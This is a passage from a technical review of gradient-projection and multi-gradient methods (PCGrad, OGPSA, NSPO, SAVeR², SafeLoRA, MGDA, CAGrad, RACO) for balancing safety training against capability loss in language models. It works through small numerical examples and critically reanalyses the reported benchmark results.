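| Safety gradient only | (−2, 4) | +2.0 | −20 |
| Corrected safety gradient only | (0, 4) | 0 | −16 |

The plain sum raises the main loss, while PCGrad lowers it but makes a ninth less progress on safety. PCGrad's direction, (0.8, 4.4), equals 3 times the main gradient plus 1.1 times the safety gradient, so a weighted sum with $\lambda$ at 0.37 and three times the learning rate would have taken the same step. With two losses, every PCGrad step is a step on some weighted sum, with weights that vary during training. A fair test of PCGrad therefore has to compare it with a weighted sum that uses a well-chosen fixed $\lambda$.

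The paper proves that for convex losses and a small enough step, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the gradients are exactly opposed and the corrected gradients are zero. In the one-parameter example with losses $(x-1)^2$ and $(x+1)^2$, PCGrad starting from $x=3$ with small steps moves left while the gradients agree and stops just past $x=1$, where the safety loss is still almost 4. Plain descent on the sum would continue to $x=0$. Both points are Pareto-optimal, but under PCGrad the starting point determines the balance between the losses, rather than the developer. The paper argues that batch noise makes exact opposition unlikely in real training.

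### Projecting at some steps or at all of them

Safety fine-tuning often leaves the main loss out of the update. In that case, only the safety gradient needs correcting, as in the last row of the table. (SafeGrad, described earlier, instead corrects the user's gradient to protect safety.) The developer still has to decide what to do when the gradients agree.

Suppose the safety gradient is (2, 4) instead of (−2, 4). A method that projects only under conflict leaves it unchanged, and the step lowers the main loss by 2 and the safety loss by 20. A method that projects every time follows (0, 4), which doesn't change the main loss and lowers the safety loss by only 16. Projecting every time therefore loses progress on both losses whenever their gradients agree. It is simpler with several gradients to protect, though, because one calculation handles them all, whereas PCGrad corrects for them one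 at a time in random order.

Either method would have worked in the two-parameter example where training in stages failed, with main loss $(x+y-1)^2$ and safety loss $(x+2y)^2$. At the starting point (0, 1) the main gradient is zero, so projection has no effect. One small safety step, with a learning rate of 0.01, moves the model to (−0.04, 0.92) and raises the main loss to 0.0144. The main gradient is now nonzero, and projection keeps $x+y$ constant for the rest of training. The model ends at (1.76, −0.88), where the safety loss is zero and the main loss is still 0.0144. Without projection, the same safety training raised the main loss to 1.44.

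With one protected direction, a projected step lowers the safety loss at $1-\cos^2$ times the unprojected rate, where the cosine is between the safety gradient and the protected gradient. The route in this example is slow, at 10% of the unprojected rate, but with a cosine of −0.1 the figure would be 99%. The first-order damage to the main loss is proportional to the cosine, while the safety progress lost by preventing that damage is proportional to the cosine's square. Projection therefore loses little safety progress when the overlap is small, but it is nearly useless when the gradients are almost opposite, and the projected gradient is zero when they are exactly opposite.

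### How OGPSA builds its protected directions

Sun, Zhang and colleagues developed Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA), which projects gradients at every step. It represents helpfulness with 200 reference examples from UltraFeedback and truthfulness with 200 from HaluEval, a collection of factual questions with correct and hallucinated answers. The gradient of the loss on each set gives one direction to protect.

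The two reference gradients usually overlap, so subtracting the safety gradient's component along each of them separately would give the wrong answer. Suppose they are (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and the safety gradient is (−1, 2, 2). Separate subtraction gives (−0.5, 1.5, 2), which still conflicts with (2, 0, 0). OGPSA first applies the Gram–Schmidt process. It scales the first reference gradient to length 1, giving (1, 0, 0), then removes that direction from the second and scales the remainder, giving (0, 1, 0). If the remainder is shorter than a set threshold, OGPSA discards it as a near-duplicate. With these perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of a matrix $U$, the corrected gradient is

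$$\tilde g_s = g_s - U\,(U^\top g_s),$$

which here is (0, 0, 2), perpendicular to both reference gradients.

Reference gradients change as the model trains, so OGPSA recomputes the basis every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and every 5 steps in DPO. The experiments used 10,000 safety examples in batches of 128, with three passes for SFT and one for DPO. An SFT run therefore takes roughly 234 steps and uses about 8 bases, while a DPO run takes roughly 78 steps and uses about 16.

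Sun, Zhang and colleagues prove that the corrected gradient gives the steepest feasible descent. A unit vector $v$ is feasible if it is perpendicular to every reference gradient, so that moving along it changes no reference loss to first order. The safety gradient is the sum of a part $g_\parallel$ inside the protected subspace and a part $g_\perp$ perpendicular to it. Any feasible $v$ is perpendicular to $g_\parallel$, so the safety loss changes at the rate $g_\perp \cdot v$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this rate is at least $-\|g_\perp\|$, and $v = -g_\perp/\|g_\perp\|$ attains it.

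The proof is correct, but its definition of "feasible" is narrower than a developer would want, because it rules out steps that lower a reference loss as well as steps that raise one. In the earlier example, where the safety gradient is (2, 4), following the full gradient lowers the safety loss by 4.47 per unit of distance and also lowers the main loss. Following the projected direction lowers the safety loss by only 4 per unit.

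The result also assumes that each update follows the corrected gradient. Adam's rescaling, described earlier, can bring the conflict back unless the developer projects the optimiser's final step instead of the gradient.

### What the average gain measures

Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested OGPSA on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The safety data paired harmful prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini. They summarise ten benchmarks in one number, the average gain, which matches the mean of the relative changes from the original model:

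$$\text{average gain} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{a_i^{\text{after}} - a_i^{\text{before}}}{a_i^{\text{before}}}.$$

For Qwen with SFT, the average gain is 33.91% with plain training and 39.06% with OGPSA. The next table breaks down this 5.15-point difference by test. The first four tests measure safety and the other six measure ability. Higher is better on all of them.

| Test | Original | SFT | SFT with OGPSA | Contribution to the difference |
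|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 65.50 | 87.00 | 87.50 | +0.1 |
| WildChat, toxic prompts | 16.00 | 64.20 | 57.60 | −4.1 |
| Stereotype | 96.74 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.0 |
| StrongReject | 44.83 | 90.48 | 87.37 | −0.7 |
| SimpleQA | 3.33 | 0.79 | 3.61 | +8.5 |
| GPQA | 34.18 | 34.18 | 34.68 | +0.1 |
| MMLU | 73.50 | 72.00 | 73.21 | +0.2 |
| IFEval | 64.33 | 57.30 | 63.03 | +0.9 |
| HHH | 88.77 | 88.34 | 89.97 | +0.2 |
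| AdvGLUE | 77.55 | 69.48 | 69.72 | 0.0 |

The advantage over plain SFT comes entirely from SimpleQA, a set of short and very hard factual questions. The original model gets only 3.33% of them right, so a change of 2.8 percentage points counts as an 85% change. IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose by twice as many points but contributed a tenth as much. Without SimpleQA, plain SFT has the higher average gain, 46.2% against 42.5%.

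SimpleQA matters nearly as much elsewhere:

| Training | Plain | OGPSA | Difference | Part due to SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SFT | 33.91 | 39.06 | 5.15 | 8.47 |
| Qwen, DPO | 16.69 | 31.44 | 14.75 | 5.35 |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 33.98 | 42.74 | 8.76 | 7.51 |
| Llama, SFT | 20.19 | 31.50 | 11.31 | 11.37 |
| Llama, DPO | 4.54 | 24.93 | 20.39 | 14.74 |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 19.74 | 32.98 | 13.24 | 15.79 |

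Sun, Zhang and colleagues recommend reading the individual scores alongside the average, and the individual scores are more informative. In the Qwen SFT comparison, OGPSA was better on all six ability tests but refused fewer of the toxic WildChat prompts, 57.6% instead of 64.2%. That could be just a different point on the same trade-off. So could the result for Llama with DPO, where OGPSA raised IFEval from 41.2 to 63.8 and MMLU from 66.2 to 71.6 but lowered StrongReject from 97.7 to 85.9.

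The strongest evidence for OGPSA comes from Qwen trained with DPO. Compared with plain DPO, OGPSA raised all four safety scores, including WildChat from 41.4 to 49.4 and StrongReject from 63.6 to 72.6. It also raised four of the six ability scores, while the other two, MMLU and AdvGLUE, fell by less than a point. If those small drops are noise, plain DPO was not on the Pareto front and some of its loss of ability was avoidable. The proof doesn't explain the safety improvement. To first order, a projected step can never lower the safety loss faster than an unprojected one, so the gain must come from how the training generalised to new prompts, or from chance. The experiments have no error bars, and two tables list different HHH scores, 89.97 and 87.07, for what seems to be the same OGPSA model. Plain SFT's score of 88.34 falls between them.

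The projection did not make the model obviously easier to jailbreak. One automated attack searches for text to append to a harmful request so that the model complies. It succeeded on 26% of prompts after SFT with OGPSA and 32% after plain SFT. For DPO, the rates were 24% with OGPSA and 54% without it.

### Stale and missing directions

The basis of protected directions apparently goes out of date within one short run. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues computed it only once, at the start of SFT, SimpleQA reached only 1.02, compared with 3.61 when they updated it every 30 steps and 0.79 without projection. IFEval fell from 63.0 to 58.0. In DPO, where the whole run is about 78 steps, a fixed basis left SimpleQA at 1.50, slightly below plain DPO.

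In DPO, increasing the update frequency from every 5 steps to every 2 raised the StrongReject score from 72.6 to 80.6 but lowered the IFEval score from 63.4 to 59.9.

The choice of reference data matters too, but the results only partly support the idea that OGPSA protects the abilities it has examples of. Protecting only the helpfulness direction during SFT left SimpleQA at 1.16, while protecting only the truthfulness direction brought it to 3.70. Yet when Sun, Zhang and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, SimpleQA still recovered to 3.44. WildChat was 66.2 and StrongReject 91.2, both slightly higher than after plain SFT, and IFEval rose to 60.6. XSTest and GPQA fell by a point or less. This version comes closer than the main one to improving on plain SFT on every benchmark.

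The 10,000 refusals more likely taught the model to avoid questions it had previously tried to answer than made it forget obscure facts, since it is hard to see why mathematics problems would protect the memory of those facts. In that case, mathematics problems and factual questions would both protect the habit of giving a definite answer, and UltraFeedback's open-ended requests would protect it less. The experiments cannot confirm this, partly because they used only the unsafe half of XSTest and so did not count refusals of harmless questions.

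OGPSA took 2 hours 56 minutes for SFT, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain training and 4 hours 5 minutes for replay with 10,000 UltraFeedback examples. Replay cut the WildChat score to 26.6 and lowered GPQA from 34.2 to 23.6, which suggests that the general data itself harmed the model. Like Tulu 3 in the previous section, UltraFeedback was not the data that Qwen had originally trained on.

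### Protecting activations instead of losses

OGPSA protects two directions in a weight space with billions of dimensions. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces NSPO, a method that protects far more directions. NSPO looks for weight changes that have no effect on what each layer computes for general text, rather than identifying which changes would affect a loss.

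Most of a transformer's parameters are in weight matrices that multiply an input vector. Let $W$ be one of these matrices, and let $K$ contain its inputs when the original model processes a sample of general text, with one column per token. The layer's outputs are $WK$. If training changes the weights by $\Delta$, the outputs become $WK + \Delta K$, so they stay the same whenever $\Delta K = 0$. Niu and colleagues describe such an update as lying in the null space of $K$.

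Suppose that general text always produces inputs along (1, 0), while a harmful prompt produces (1, 3). The second column of $W$ multiplies only the second entry of the input, so changing that column has no effect on general text and a large effect on the harmful prompt. NSPO restricts safety training to changes like this.

To find them, Niu and colleagues run 1,000 general examples, drawn from common-sense, mathematics and code datasets, through the original model. With many thousands of tokens $K$ is too large to handle conveniently, so they use the activation covariance $KK^\top$, a square matrix with the same null space and one row per input dimension. (It is "non-central", meaning that they do not subtract the average activation first.) They compute its eigenvectors, discard those with eigenvalues above 0.0005, and collect the rest as the columns of $\hat U$. During training, each layer's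 gradient becomes

$$\nabla_W J \;\rightarrow\; (\nabla_W J)\,\hat U \hat U^\top.$$

Each eigenvalue here is the total squared activation along its eigenvector over all the sampled tokens. A true null space would require eigenvalues of exactly zero, which real activations rarely produce, so the threshold leaves room for learning. It also limits the error, measured as the total squared change in a layer's outputs on the sampled tokens, to 0.0005 times the squared size of the weight change.

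This guarantee is stronger than OGPSA's for the inputs it covers. The equation $\Delta K = 0$ holds exactly for a step of any size. If the first layer's outputs on the sampled text stay the same, so do the second layer's inputs, and so on up the network. The map of protected directions therefore stays valid, and NSPO computes it only once. This holds as long as every layer that changes satisfies the constraint. Adam could violate the constraint by rescaling entries after the projection, as it could with OGPSA.

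Niu and colleagues go further and conclude that the update does not degrade the model's general capabilities. Their proof covers only the activations that the original model produced on the 1,000 sampled examples. Other text is also protected if its activations stay within the same directions, which is plausible for similar text but not proven. In the small example, safety training could change the answer to an unsampled prompt that produced the input (1, 0.5).

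They also prove that the projected gradient never opposes the original safety gradient. The inner product of the two is $\|(\nabla_W J)\,\hat U\|^2$, which cannot be negative but can be zero. Harmful prompts are made of ordinary words, so most of their activations probably lie in the directions that general text uses. If all of them did, the projected gradient would be zero and the model would learn nothing about safety.

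### NSPO without the KL penalty

NSPO is a version of the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO in which a safety classifier provides the reward. Niu and colleagues remove GRPO's KL penalty because it pulls the model back towards the less safe starting model.

The NSPO paper's comparison of three variants supports dropping the KL penalty. GRPO without the penalty made the models safe but damaged general ability, GRPO with the penalty kept general ability but lost much of the safety, and NSPO largely kept both. The safety improvement seems to come mainly from the reinforcement learning, with the projection preserving general ability. The comparison used only one strength of KL penalty, which the main text gives as 0.1 and the appendix as 0.001, so a better-tuned penalty might have done better. Dropping the penalty also saves time. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an NSPO step took 85 seconds and an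 ordinary GRPO step took 108, because NSPO does not run the reference model.

The table compares NSPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with BFPO, a preference-training method that uses both safety and general data. The first three rows give the percentage of harmful prompts that produced a harmful answer, so lower is better.

| Test | Original | NSPO | BFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.50 | 0.18 | 4.16 |
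| SORRY-Bench | 34.15 | 16.81 | 29.73 |
| ALERT | 3.81 | 1.00 | 7.22 |
| AlpacaEval | 96.15 | 93.23 | 97.20 |
| GSM8K | 75.44 | 76.42 | 78.32 |
| MATH | 27.55 | 27.10 | 28.10 |
| MMLU | 63.79 | 63.64 | 63.98 |

NSPO almost eliminated harmful answers on HarmBench, using 40% of the safety dataset and no general data in training. Most ability scores barely changed, but the score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to an older model's, fell by 2.9 points. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 13.83% to 0.50%, and the AlpacaEval score did not change.

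BFPO was better than NSPO on six of seven ability tests for Llama, and NSPO was better on six of seven safety tests. BFPO's lead in ability could come from its general data, which can teach new skills as well as protect existing ones, while projection can only protect existing skills. NSPO's lead in safety could come from reinforcement learning rather than projection, because BFPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

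Protecting more directions should leave less room for safety. Niu and colleagues report that ability improved and safety declined as they raised the number of general examples used to build the projection from about 500 to 2,000. Their full results for Qwen are less consistent. Averaged over six safety tests, the rate of harmful answers was 4.1% with 512 examples, 4.9% with 1,024, 4.8% with 1,536 and 4.5% with 2,048. Average ability rose from 58.8 to 59.4 at 1,536 examples, then slipped to 59.2 at 2,048. Safety did decline steadily on two of the tests, with harmful answers rising from 0.56% to 1.21% on ALERT and from 0.34% to 1.02% on HarmfulQA. The effect of the eigenvalue threshold is clearer. Raising it from 0.0005 to 0.05, which protects fewer directions, lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 4.7% to 4.2%.

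These effects are small, and so was the effect of changing which text to protect. A projection built from code alone preserved performance on mathematics, and vice versa. Different kinds of text probably share most of their activation directions, which would help the guarantee extend to text outside the sample. Ordinary instructions were a partial exception, with an AlpacaEval score of 92.4 for the code projection and 94.4 for one built from a mixture.

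### SAVeR² and the per-sample conflict score

In SAVeR², Sun, Liu and colleagues return to projecting only under conflict. The method trains a reasoning model on safety prompts and reasoning problems together and looks for the vector closest to the safety gradient that does not conflict with the reasoning gradient $g_r$. The answer is

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\; g_s \cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r,$$

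which is PCGrad's correction applied to the safety gradient only. The reasoning gradient stays whole.

A severe conflict would remove most of the safety gradient, so SAVeR² also tries to reduce the conflict beforehand. It gives each reasoning problem $i$, with gradient $v_i$, a conflict score

$$\phi_i = \max(0,\; -g_s \cdot v_i),$$

and builds the reasoning gradient from only the problems with the lowest scores. A single forward-mode derivative calculation yields the scores for a whole batch by measuring how each problem's loss would change along the safety gradient. SAVeR² therefore never has to store a separate gradient, with billions of entries, for every problem.

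This selection preserves the safety gradient partly by excluding the problems with the highest scores, which are the ones on which safety training does the most harm. Suppose three problems have inner products of 2, −1 and −4 with the safety gradient. Their average is −1, so SAVeR² would project the safety gradient. If it first drops the problem with the highest score, the one at −4, the average of the other two is 0.5 and the safety gradient stays unchanged. The loss on the dropped problem then rises by 4 units per unit of learning rate, and the model doesn't train on that problem in this step.

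Sun, Liu and colleagues prove that the total loss of reasoning performance over $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\,\big(\|\Delta\theta_1\|^2 + \dots + \|\Delta\theta_T\|^2\big),$$

where $L$ is the largest curvature of the reasoning objective along the path and $\Delta\theta_t$ is the change in the parameters at step $t$. No first-order term appears, because projection has removed it. How much the bound promises depends on $L$. For 160 steps, each of length 0.001, a curvature of 50 gives a bound of 0.004. With steps of 0.01 and a curvature of 1,000, it is 8, which means nothing for a reward that cannot exceed 1. The proof also uses the gradient of the full reasoning objective, while the algorithm uses a small batch from which it has removed the most affected problems.

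In a 7-billion-parameter model, Sun, Liu and colleagues switched off only the projection, the part of the method meant to preserve reasoning. The MATH-500 score fell from 93.1 to 90.6, and the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test with 166 problems, fell from 33.7 to 32.5. These are differences of about twelve mathematics problems and two programming problems, so the projection helped a little at most. Training on safety prompts alone, which removed the reasoning data and with it the projection's purpose, gave 90.6 and 30.1.

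The finished 7-billion-parameter model still solved only 33.7% of programming problems, compared with 39.8% for the original, although it gained slightly in mathematics and general knowledge. The 671-billion-parameter version lost 1.3 points on MMLU. The claim that SAVeR² eliminates the tax is therefore roughly right on average, but not for every ability.

### An outside check on SafeLoRA

The results for OGPSA, NSPO and SAVeR² come from the teams that developed them. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, from the National Research Council Canada, independently evaluates a related method, SafeLoRA, which protects safety when a user trains a model for a new task. SafeLoRA treats the difference between the weights of the aligned model and its unaligned base version as a safety subspace. After training, it projects the LoRA update onto this subspace wherever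 the two are not similar enough. The projection happens only once and needs no data.

The evaluation covered four models and four tasks with checkable answers, with several LoRA settings for each. The table shows accuracy followed by the percentage of harmful answers. "Most accurate" and "safest" refer to the SafeLoRA versions that did best on each measure.

| Model and task | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
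|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, school mathematics | 68.5 / 6.9 | 67.8 / 3.2 | 49.7 / 2.5 |
| Llama 1B, science | 55.4 / 10.8 | 47.4 / 8.3 | 46.3 / 6.0 |
| Llama 8B, science | 74.1 / 3.6 | 69.9 / 6.7 | 67.7 / 3.3 |
| Qwen 4B, school mathematics | 72.8 / 8.5 | 79.1 / 6.9 | 78.1 / 6.6 |
| Qwen 8B, science | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

On the Llama models, the loss of accuracy mentioned earlier ranged from zero to almost 19 points. On the smaller Qwen model, SafeLoRA improved both accuracy and safety in mathematics. On science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA versions of Llama 8B and Qwen 8B were less accurate and less safe than plain LoRA.

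SafeLoRA projects an update onto a subspace, while OGPSA and NSPO project it away from one, so SafeLoRA's failures do not directly apply to them. But SafeLoRA's projection helped one model and harmed another, and its results varied with the task and settings. OGPSA and NSPO have each been tested so far only by their own developers, on one Llama model and the Qwen2.5 family.

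## Tuned weights against multi-gradient methods

Gradient projection is one of a family of methods that compute a separate gradient for each loss and combine the gradients by a rule. These methods take more compute per step than adding the losses together. The extra compute would be justified if they reached trade-offs between safety and ability that no choice of $\lambda$ could reach. Otherwise, some choice of $\lambda$ would give the same trade-off with less compute per step.

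### Where a weighted sum cannot reach

Each model can be plotted as a point, with its main loss on the horizontal axis and its safety loss on the vertical axis. Models with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on $\lambda$. Minimising the sum slides this line towards the lower left until it touches the last achievable point. If the Pareto front curves like a bowl, every point on it can be reached with some $\lambda$. If the middle of the front bulges towards the upper right, the line last touches the front only at its ends, and no $\lambda$ reaches the points between them.

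The one-parameter example with losses $(x-1)^2$ and $(x+1)^2$ has a bowl-shaped front. The weighted sum is lowest at $x=(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, so varying $\lambda$ reaches every Pareto-optimal model between $x=1$ and $x=-1$. Replacing each loss $L$ with $1-e^{-L}$ doesn't change how it ranks the models, so the same models are Pareto-optimal. But the two losses now add up to 1.26 at $x=0$, where each is 0.63, and to 0.98 at $x=1$, where they are 0 and 0.98. As $\lambda$ rises past 1, the best model jumps from about $x=0.96$ to about $x=-0.96$, and no value of $\lambda$ selects a model in between.

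The bulge here comes entirely from how the losses are measured, so going back to the original losses would remove it. Next-token losses are convex in the model's output probabilities, so a model that could represent every distribution would have no bulge between two such losses. In a real network, a bulge could come from limited capacity or from a different kind of safety loss, such as an erasure objective that raises a next-token loss.

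### MGDA and the shortest vector

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), published by Jean-Antoine Désidéri in 2012, looks for a step that lowers every loss. With two losses, it solves

$$\min_{0\le\alpha\le1}\;\big\|\alpha\, g_m+(1-\alpha)\,g_s\big\|^2.$$

If both gradients are drawn as arrows from the same origin, the possible combinations end on the straight line segment between their tips. MGDA picks the shortest arrow from the origin to that segment. Setting the derivative to zero gives

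$$\alpha^*=\frac{(g_s-g_m)\cdot g_s}{\|g_m-g_s\|^2},$$

which MGDA cuts off at 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. When $\alpha^*$ is inside the range, the resulting direction $d$ is perpendicular to the segment, so $d\cdot g_m=d\cdot g_s=\|d\|^2$ and a step against $d$ lowers both losses at the same rate. At a cut-off, $d$ is simply the shorter gradient, and the other loss falls at least as fast. If $d$ is zero, the model is Pareto-stationary and MGDA stops.

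In the PCGrad example, the gradients were (1, 0) for the main loss and (−2, 4) for the safety loss. For these gradients, $\alpha^*=0.88$ and $d=(0.64, 0.48)$, so each loss falls by 0.64 per unit of learning rate. PCGrad lowered the main loss by 0.8 and the safety loss by 16.

Equal progress is often the wrong goal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, point out that the smallest gradient has the most influence on MGDA's direction, so a loss that has nearly converged slows progress on one that hasn't. This is a serious problem for safety training, which starts from a model whose main gradient may already be small. If that gradient is exactly zero, MGDA doesn't update the model at all, however unsafe it is.

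With MGDA, as with PCGrad, the starting point determines the balance between the losses, rather than the developer. In the one-parameter example, MGDA stops at $x=1$ if it starts at $x=3$, and at $x=-1$ if it starts at $x=-3$. If it starts anywhere between $-1$ and $1$, it doesn't move.

### CAGrad and a chosen weighting

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method from 2021, gives the developer some control over this balance. It starts from a combined gradient $g_0$, which can use any weights the developer chooses, and searches nearby directions for the one that helps the worse-off loss most:

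$$\max_{d}\;\min(g_m\cdot d,\; g_s\cdot d)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d-g_0\|\le c\,\|g_0\|.$$

The solution is $g_0$ plus a correction of length $c\,\|g_0\|$ in the direction of a mixture of the two gradients. When $c=0$, CAGrad is gradient descent on the weighted sum, and as $c$ grows, its direction approaches MGDA's.

With equal weights, the gradients above give $g_0=(-0.5, 2)$. A plain step raises the main loss by 0.5 and lowers the safety loss by 9. With $c=0.4$, CAGrad moves along about (0.32, 2) instead, which lowers the main loss by 0.32 and the safety loss by 7.35.

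When $c$ is below 1, the correction is always shorter than $g_0$ and can't reverse it. Every sufficiently small step therefore lowers the weighted sum, and CAGrad can stop only where the gradient of that sum is zero. Plain descent on the weighted sum stops at the same kind of point. CAGrad might reach a better minimum on a complicated loss surface by taking a different route, but it isn't designed to reach the middle of a bulge.

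### Evidence for tuned weights

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) ran the most careful sweep in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* They trained small Transformers to translate English into both French and a second language, which was Chinese, German or Romanian. They weighted the two tasks by changing each language's share of the training data, which has the same effect on the expected loss as multiplying the losses by weights. For each language pair, they trained 54 models, one for each combination of nine sampling rates and six learning rates. They compared these with MGDA, PCGrad and three other multi-task optimization methods, using the same batch size, number of steps and range of learning rates.

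On training loss, every multi-gradient method reached a point on the same trade-off curve as the weighted sums. Most of these methods barely changed the two languages' weights during training, so they were in effect weighted sums with fixed weights. With Romanian, which had about 600,000 training examples against 41 million for French, weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test loss on both languages. The multi-gradient methods settled near equal weights and did clearly worse.

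Computing separate gradients also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. A network four times as deep, trained on a weighted sum of the losses, ran at about the same speed as the multi-gradient methods and improved performance on both languages.

Xin and colleagues suspect that poorly tuned baselines explain many of the gains reported for specialized methods. They simulated studies that each tried only three learning rates. The standard deviation of the best result was six to seven times as large across different choices of those rates as across random seeds. Repeating a run with several seeds therefore does not make up for trying so few learning rates.

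Kurin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022 by a different argument. According to Xin and colleagues' summary, Kurin's group held that special methods act mainly as regularisers, and that an equally weighted sum of the losses with careful regularisation matches them on popular benchmarks. Kurin's group also found that some special methods trained up to 35 times more slowly. Xin and colleagues disagree about using equal weights. On CityScapes, a set of street images, one loss was about ten times as large as the other, and most of their best models gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2.

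Xin and colleagues prove that weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front when the losses are convex, but their networks' losses were not convex. They trained the networks from scratch, whereas safety training starts from a model that has already learned language modelling, one of its two tasks. They also used supervised learning and left open whether reinforcement learning behaves the same way.

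### A proof that weights can fail

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, prove that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal models even in a simple network with two layers and no nonlinearity. The first layer compresses the input into $q$ numbers that all $k$ tasks share, and each task has its own output weights. Every task uses the same inputs and a squared-error loss. If $q$ is at least $k$, the network can fit every task as well as a linear model can, so there is no trade-off and any positive weights give the best fit on every task. If $q$ is smaller, the tasks compete for capacity.

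Hu and colleagues analyse the two extremes, $q=1$ and $q=k-1$. For $q=1$, weighted sums reach the whole front if the signs of some tasks' ideal predictions can be flipped so that no two tasks' predictions have a negative inner product. (Flipping a sign is harmless, because flipping the matching output weight compensates for it.) They also prove that this condition is necessary under mild assumptions about the shape of the front, which aren't needed when there are three tasks.

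The failure arises, for example, with three tasks whose ideal predictions have length 1 and pairwise inner products of −0.2. Flipping the sign of one prediction changes the sign of two inner products, so one or three of them are always negative. A network that computes a single number shared by all three tasks can account for 36% of each task's squared target, and no other setting improves one task without hurting another. The same network can instead account for 80% of any one task and 20% of each of the other two. With weights that add up to 1, the balanced model scores 0.36 on the weighted average, while favouring the task with the largest weight always scores at least 0.40, so no weights select the balanced model.

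An experiment by Hu and colleagues agrees with the proof. They trained a network of width 1 to predict the torque of three robot joints, using 100,000 random weightings. The results clustered where the network did well on one or two joints, while MGDA and a variant of it found balanced models that none of the weightings had produced.

This failure needs at least three losses, because with two, flipping one sign always removes a negative inner product. In this setting, a developer who adds one safety loss to the main loss would not encounter it, but one who combines losses for ability, refusal and erasure might. It is uncertain how far the result applies to language models, because they are nonlinear and the rank-1 LoRA result suggests that refusal needs very little capacity.

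Hu and colleagues' remedy is to train several models with different weights and pick one at random for each input. In the three-task example, picking each of the three lopsided models equally often accounts for 40% of each task on average, which is more than the balanced model achieves. This would be a poor way to make a model safe, though, because a user could repeat a harmful request until a less safe model answered.

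They do not dispute Xin and colleagues' measurements, but they point out that a theorem about convex losses can't explain results from deep networks. The two papers are compatible, because tuned weights can in theory miss parts of the Pareto front without those parts mattering in the networks people train.

### Finding the weights in one run

The practical objection to tuned weights is that searching for them takes a lot of compute. In *AutoScale*, Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this search by choosing weights during the first fifth of a single run and then keeping them fixed. One version chooses weights that minimise the condition number of the gradients, which is close to 1 when the weighted gradients have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular.

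They chose this measure after training networks with 19 different weightings. The better weightings had lower condition numbers and gradients of more similar length. The cosine between gradients, which does not depend on their lengths, did not separate good weightings from bad ones.

The table gives the average drop in performance, in percent, compared with training a separate network for each task. Negative numbers are improvements.

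| Method | NuScenes | CityScapes | NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1.14 | 10.62 | 0.97 |
| Best of 20 weightings | −0.44 | −1.42 | −6.73 |
| AutoScale (condition number) | −0.37 | −0.03 | −5.67 |
| PCGrad | 4.41 | 10.07 | −1.04 |
| MGDA | 5.57 | 22.88 | 0.11 |
| Best special method | 0.63 | −0.92 | −6.35 |

The best weights found by search outperformed the special methods on all three datasets, but the search used 20 training runs and each special method used one. Such a search is hard to carry out on NuScenes, a driving dataset where one run takes 156 hours. AutoScale beat every special method on NuScenes and took less than half as long per step as PCGrad or MGDA, but one special method beat it on each of the other two datasets. All three datasets consist of street, driving or indoor scenes, so the results provide little evidence about language models.

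### RACO on helpfulness and harmlessness

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted CAGrad to language models in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, calling their method RACO. It uses two DPO losses, one based on people's judgements of which response is more helpful and the other on their judgements of which is less harmful. The developer gives the losses weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that add up to 1.

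Chen and colleagues found that CAGrad often corrects too far towards the loss with the smaller weight. RACO therefore caps each loss's share of the correction, $p_i$, at its chosen weight:

$$\tilde p_i=\min(p_i,\,w_i).$$

In the toy example, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95. CAGrad assigns shares of 0.69 and 0.31, so its correction partly opposes the weighted gradient (their cosine is −0.46). Clipping cuts the first share to 0.05 and raises the cosine to 0.98.

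They prove that RACO, like CAGrad, can settle only where the gradient of the weighted loss $L_w$ is zero. For smooth losses and a small enough learning rate, the smallest squared gradient over $T$ steps is at most

$$\frac{2L_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(1-c^2)\,T}.$$

Setting $c=0$ gives plain descent and the tightest bound. At $c=0.8$, the bound is 2.8 times as large. The proof assumes exact gradients, while real training uses noisy batches. A second theorem shows that with two losses, clipping can speed up progress relative to unclipped CAGrad, but it does not cover the comparison with the plain weighted sum.

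The toy example shows why that matters. After one step the clipped method had the lowest weighted loss, but after 100 steps the plain weighted sum did:

| Method, after 100 steps | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The two losses in this example reward opposite answers to every prompt, so one can calculate the Pareto front exactly. All three results lie on it to within rounding. The methods differ only in how they balanced the two losses, and the plain sum came closest to the balance specified by the weights.

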